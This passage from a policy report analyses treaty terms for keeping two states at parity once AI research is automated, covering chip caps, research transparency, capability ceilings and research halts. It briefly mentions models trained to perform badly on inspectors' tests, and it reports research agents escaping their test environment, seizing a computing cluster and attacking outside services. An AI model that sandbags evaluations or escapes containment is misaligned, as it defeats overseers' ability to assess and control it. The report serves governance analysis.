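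The secret project's research effort would be too small to make much of that progress itself, so most of its improvements would have to leak from open research. Plan A therefore proposes limiting algorithmic progress and raising capability mainly by adding compute, which a secret project cannot copy. It compares four transparency regimes, which would let different amounts of research leak. The project could also use distillation, training on the outputs of approved models in the inference centres. If this helped as much as having four times as many chips, as the Institute for Progress estimates it does for China today, it would take two years off the twofold case.

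It also matters when a treaty begins. If it began before AI could do research, a state's hidden chips would at first have no automated researcher to run. If it began afterwards, the state could keep a copy of its best model at the secret site, and inspecting declared data centres would not remove it.

Tracking would also have to become more thorough every year. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI that takes a city-sized data centre to train today may eventually need only the hardware of a university laboratory, and then a few scattered machines would be enough to break the agreement. If the number of chips needed for a given training run halved every year, a run that needed one million chips when a treaty was signed would need about 1,000 ten years later.

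## What treaty terms could preserve parity once research is automated?

A treaty that limits only chips will weaken over time if dangerous AI needs fewer chips each year. Automated research could make that requirement fall faster, and the state with the best automated researchers would benefit most. To preserve parity between two states, a treaty therefore needs terms that restrict software progress or compensate for it. The table compares six options, assuming State A automates its research first and State B follows.

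| Treaty term | State A's lead | Who gains | Can inspectors check it? | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chip caps alone | Untouched, and may grow | The state that had fewer chips | Mostly, and soon | Falls as software improves |
| Limit on compute for automated research | Grows more slowly | The state that automates later | With great difficulty | Full-speed research could resume almost at once |
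| Open research | Shrinks as methods spread | State B, but also secret projects | Yes, if each side audits the other's research centres | Similar for both, and falling |
| Shared ceiling on capability | Hidden in cheaper methods | State B in capability, State A in cost | Only with access to unreleased models | Shorter for State A |
| Halt to large training runs and research | Frozen | Whoever leads at signing | Training yes, research partly | Steady if research really stops |
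| Unequal caps | Offset, if the ratio is right | The state with weaker software | The chips yes, the right ratio no | Shorter for State B if it copies State A's methods |

The terms that inspectors can check most easily do the least about software.

### Equal caps and limits on research compute

An equal chip cap does not affect State A's software lead. In the two-state model, the gap widens or narrows depending on the returns to research, and State B can only hope that progress slows before the gap becomes decisive.

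Breakout time falls for both states. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to train AI to a fixed level of capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, the forbidden system from earlier sections, which State B could train in 1,000 days with all its chips, would take 333 days after one year under the treaty and 37 days after three. If automation doubled the pace of software progress, State B would reach 37 days in 18 months. State A, with methods twice as good, would need half as long at every point.

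A treaty could also limit the number of chips each state uses for automated research. In the earlier example, State A has 4,000 human researchers to State B's 1,000 and runs twice as many automated ones per chip. With 100,000 chips each, they had totals of 204,000 and 101,000 human and automated researchers. A limit of 20,000 chips each would reduce these totals to 44,000 and 21,000. On Forethought's median assumption about extra labour, both states' software would improve at a little over 60 percent of its previous pace, but State A would still have about twice as much research labour as State B.

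A limit set in researcher-equivalents would do more for parity. If each state were limited to 20,000, the totals would be 24,000 and 21,000. But auditors would have to measure how much research each state's model can do per chip, and both states would want to understate that figure.

A limit on automated researchers alone also leaves a loophole, because a state could move the chips that ran them to experiments. If a state with 200,000 experiment chips and 100,000 research-agent chips switched off 80,000 of its research-agent chips, its research effort would fall by about 42 percent, using Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds on compute. If it moved those 80,000 chips to experiments instead, its effort would fall by only 27 percent.

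The Institute for Progress would close that loophole by specifying where the resources should go. Governments would identify which automated research activities pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed one would have incentives to shift compute and staff to serving customers and building applications, or to research that makes models safer and society more resilient. The institute doesn't propose specific numbers. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to draft guidelines in advance, including thresholds, required levels of human oversight and the split between capability and safety research.

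The institute designed these thresholds to manage risk, and even a "paced" version might allow much faster progress than today's. They would help preserve parity only if both states adopted them and State A reached them first. State A would then slow down while State B caught up to the threshold. But State A would keep its automated researcher and its chips, so it could resume research at full speed as soon as it reassigned them.

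### Publishing the research

A treaty could instead remove State A's lead by making its methods public. Plan A compares four transparency regimes.

- Under total research transparency, the public can see nearly all algorithms, code and documentation from leading projects. Model weights and much of the training data stay secret.
- Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a security boundary with auditors from both countries. Models, edited reports and the researchers themselves can leave.
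- Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors live on site and cannot communicate with the outside world. Finished models still go to the data centres that serve customers.
- The last regime bans compute-intensive AI research, so it produces few new methods to leak.

The paper gives very rough guesses that 67, 47 and 14 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under the first three regimes. Its authors are not security experts and would like people who are to make their own estimates.

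The next table shows two consequences of these guesses. The leaked share is a share of progress measured in doublings. The third column is for a case in which State A improves its software tenfold and State B learns only what leaks. The fourth is for the previous section's secret project, which had 15,000 hidden chips, in a case where legal research improves software threefold a year.

| Regime | Share leaked | State A's remaining advantage | Secret project's time to the forbidden system |
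|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 2.1-fold | 8 years |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 3.4-fold | 11 years |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 7.2-fold | 28 years |

Openness therefore narrows the gap between the two states but also helps anyone who is cheating. Plan A still recommends total transparency, on the grounds that poor regulation is a bigger worry than secret projects. Transparency would let outside experts check whether new models were safe, and companies would have less reason to race for algorithms that their competitors would see immediately. Plan A's limits on algorithmic progress would reduce how much leaks to a secret project. If legal research improved software only 1.5-fold a year, the secret project would need about 18 years even if two-thirds of that progress leaked.

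The middle rows may overstate the gap between the signatories. Under filtered transparency, each government's auditors would see more than the public does and could report some of it home, which they could not do under algorithmic security.

Published algorithms would not include State A's automated researcher. Plan A protects model weights by limiting the data that can leave a research centre to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take nearly 12 days to copy, while the code for a new method could leave in seconds. But the plan would also let anyone buy compute inside the research centres, with the same access to frontier AI as the companies' own staff. State B could therefore use State A's automated researcher without having its weights.

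State A would keep some advantages under open research, because gains from large datasets leak less easily than a new model design and State A would have used each method first. Leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch would probably dislike open research, since it gives a rival the results of American work. Open research makes the two states' breakout times more nearly equal, because both know the same methods, but every published improvement shortens those times.

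### A shared ceiling on capability

The two states could agree on a limit to how capable either state's models may be, and raise it for both at the same time. Plan A includes a schedule for doing this.

A capability ceiling equalises models but not the compute needed to make them. Suppose the parties raise the ceiling to a level that State B can reach in 100 days with all its chips, while State A needs 50. If each state may deploy its new model as soon as it is ready, State A has the better model for 50 days. If State A has to wait for State B, it has a million chips free for those 50 days, which it could use to serve customers or to run automated researchers that would further improve its methods. That research would leave the two states with equal models but increasingly unequal breakout times, so a capability ceiling works poorly without limits on research.

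Inspectors would test models against the ceiling, but a state could keep a stronger model for internal use or train one to perform badly on the tests. Inspectors would need access to research centres to catch this. The parties would also have to agree on when to raise the ceiling. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, says that Plan A has "no actual decision procedures", although the plan is detailed on how to make compute visible and deter defection. A leader and a follower could easily disagree about timing, since the leader would lose more from each month of delay.

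### Davidson's objection to Plan A

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the slowdown in Plan A could make a later race much faster. Plan A pauses most software progress from about 2030 but lets the stock of chips keep growing, roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The explosion would then be about 25 times as fast if the agreement failed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it failed in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

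Companies would publish new algorithms, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. The banned algorithms would add to the overhang, because a state that left the agreement could use them all almost immediately. More countries and companies would also acquire enough chips to start an intelligence explosion of their own.

The 600-fold figure is probably too high. Under Gan's square-root rule, a 10,000-fold increase in compute would make progress only 100 times faster, though that would still fit a year's progress into less than four days. A reply to the LessWrong copy of Davidson's post points out, as Ord and Trammell do, that some steps take time no matter how much compute is available, which makes a one-day explosion much less plausible.

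Plan A was written with this problem in mind, partly because Davidson raised it on a draft. It proposes making the growth in compute reversible through mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted permission from China to keep running. China would build its data centres in Canada and need permission from the United States. If either side broke the agreement, the other would withhold permission and destroy the data centres. Using third-country sites would let a state do this without bloodshed or a world war, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of 80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

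Davidson doubts this would work. If detection took days, the defector might finish its intelligence explosion first, or copy its weights and methods somewhere safe before the strike. The defector could also secretly disable the shutdown mechanism or send troops to defend its data centres. Adding Europe as a third power would complicate matters, because its data centres would have to be within reach of both rivals, and the United States could no longer destroy all of them alone.

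Davidson's greatest concern is whether the injured side would carry out its threat to destroy the defector's data centres. If the United States defects and China destroys the American data centres, the United States will destroy China's, whereas if China races instead, both keep theirs. Destruction would also damage China's relative position. In Plan A's 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent, but each country also keeps chips in "cold storage" in proportion to its share before the deal, which was 80 percent for the United States and 8 percent for China. If only the chips in cold storage survived, the ratio would go from about 2 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The strikes would also have to hit chip factories and robots, and therefore most of the physical economy, or the defector could rebuild. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide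 whether to retaliate as the overhang grows.

The power to destroy a rival's compute, meant as a deterrent to keep the two sides level, could also give the state that relies less on AI a way to attack. The same LessWrong critique describes a scenario in which China decides that the loss of everyone's chips would hurt the United States more, because the US economy depends on them more.

Davidson leans towards the opposite design, in which the parties freeze chip production and let software improve slowly, though he is not sure it is better. Less unused compute would build up, and the parties could always add chips later, whereas getting rid of valuable chips already built would be very hard. The drawbacks are that software leaks more easily to secret projects, and that gains from larger models are probably safer than gains from new methods. His design is close to a hard chip cap and has the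 same weakness for parity, because it moves all the competition into software, where State A leads.

### Stopping the research

A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025, would stop both kinds of progress. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs could go ahead freely.

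These thresholds work together with the limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a theoretical 10^15 operations a second each, they would reach the threshold for monitoring in about a week and the threshold for a ban in two years.

If research continued, that protection would not last. At threefold software progress a year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below a single chip within about two and a half years to restrict the same capabilities. A single advance could also weaken the limit suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. They therefore want legal bans on research into more capable AI and on research that would undermine verification, with exemptions for safe and narrow uses such as self-driving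 cars.

Enforcement of the proposed research ban relies on few people being able to do this work, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research.

Automation undermines this approach, because a few loyal engineers could then run the banned research. Scher and colleagues say that if developers train a system that can substantially automate AI development before the agreement begins, governments will have to control inference as well as training, through more invasive measures. The halt is therefore much easier to enforce if the parties sign before either has automated its research.

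A treaty that banned AI research and large training runs would freeze State A's lead at signing. People could keep using existing models, but the limit on new training would be far below the compute used to train today's leading models, so State B could not train a model to match State A's. This lead would matter even more if State A's model could do research, because State A would then gain more than State B from breaking the research ban.

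Breakout time would depend on the chips that remain. At top speed, a million H100s perform 10^24 operations in 17 minutes and 10^27 in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues accept that this could leave little time to respond, and they rely on monitoring and enforcement, from sanctions up to direct disruption of a forbidden project. If governments also dismantled existing chips and the supply chain, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the version without dismantling to preserve the economic value of current AI. Under either version, breakout time would stay fairly stable if the research really stopped. This isn't true of any other option.

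An agreement between the United States and China alone would not hold indefinitely. Scher and colleagues expect the next closest country to reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years, so they want a council led by the two powers to bring in the rest of the world. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to halt.

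### Giving the follower more chips

If State A's software does twice as much with each chip, the treaty could compensate by allowing State B more chips. How many more depends on how much better software helps with experiments, which is disputed. Suppose better software lets State A run twice as many automated researchers per chip but does nothing for its experiments. If experiments have two-thirds of the weight in research output and researchers have one-third, State B needs the cube root of 2, or about 1.26, chips for each of State A's. If the same software also halves the compute that each experiment needs, State B needs two chips for each of State A's.

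With a cap of one million chips for State A, the fair cap for State B would therefore be between 1.26 million and two million. If the lower figure were right and negotiators chose the higher one, State B's research effort would be 59 percent greater than State A's.

The ratio would also keep changing. In the accelerating version of the two-state model, State A's software goes from 2.6 times as good as State B's at month 6 to ten times as good at month 15. Building new data centres takes between four months and a year, so State B's extra chips would arrive after the ratio had changed, unless State A switched off some of its own chips instead. Both governments would have reason to understate the quality of their software, State A to avoid a lower relative cap and State B to win a higher one.

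Copying could then turn the compensation into an advantage. If State B held two million chips and stole State A's weights and methods, it would have twice State A's research effort and need half as long to break out.

Plan A's division of chips favours the leader. The American share falls from 80 to 35 percent and China's rises from 8 to 20, which reduces the ratio from ten to one to less than two to one. Davidson worries that this shift, together with published algorithms, would leave China in a much stronger position than today if the agreement collapsed. He would like a variant that does more to preserve the current balance.

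### Would either side sign?

A state that is behind may welcome an enforced tie. An equal cap would stop its rival from adding chips, and open research would let it use its rival's methods. The leader would lose its extra chips and its lead. By the Institute for Progress's conversion, a tenfold advantage in compute is worth a lead of about 11 months, and no other treaty term would restore that.

The leading state might still sign if it feared the technology more than it feared its rival. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have also suggested they would support managing the pace. The institute finds the risks plausible but hard to evaluate, and warns that rules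 binding only American companies could put them at a disadvantage.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. By Amodei's reasoning, a government that wants time for safety work should first extend its lead, for instance by tightening chip controls.

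But slowing down reduces the lead less than this implies, because part of the follower's progress comes from the leader. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. A partial slowdown reduces the lead even more slowly. Suppose both states start at the same pace, half of State B's pace comes from copying, and State A halves its own pace. State B then slows by a quarter, and a seven-month lead lasts 28 months, compared with 14 if State B didn't slow.

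An equal cap weakens that reply because Gan's follower catches up much sooner when it has as much compute as the leader, so a leader that accepts equal chips has less room to slow down afterwards. Automation also weakens it, because once State B runs its own automated researchers, it depends less on copying and continues at closer to full speed when State A slows.

Mowshowitz lists among the main objections to Plan A that neither America nor China would ever do it. Kyle Corbitt, whom he quotes, cannot see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on the grounds that their country is an easy target for the United States. The journalist Timothy B. Lee rejects the premise that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also thinks the plan is unlikely to happen, but considers it worth promoting because its core, verification and strong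 transparency, would help even if governments carried out only part of the plan.

Chinese official statements put equality first. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, declares that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes technological monopolies, unilateral coercive measures, and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. These positions fit an equal cap or shared research better than a halt that freezes an American lead or a chip split that gives the United States the larger share. The initiative does not commit China to limiting its own research.

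### What governments have agreed so far

The AI dialogue, the incident channel and the presidents' reported agreement on military decisions are much narrower than any of the six options. Washington and Beijing even use different names for the talks, which the US calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

None of the announced terms limits automated research or requires either country to report how much of it takes place. The incident channel comes closest. A government could use it to warn its rival if research agents escaped, as unreleased OpenAI models did in July when they broke out of their test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. The government would not have to disclose what the agents were working on.

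In August, the Institute for Progress recommended that the US government use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It also recommended that Washington tighten chip controls to extend the American lead, which would give the United States more time and bargaining power but make an equal cap harder to negotiate. By some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people worldwide work on technology for verifying how a rival uses its chips.
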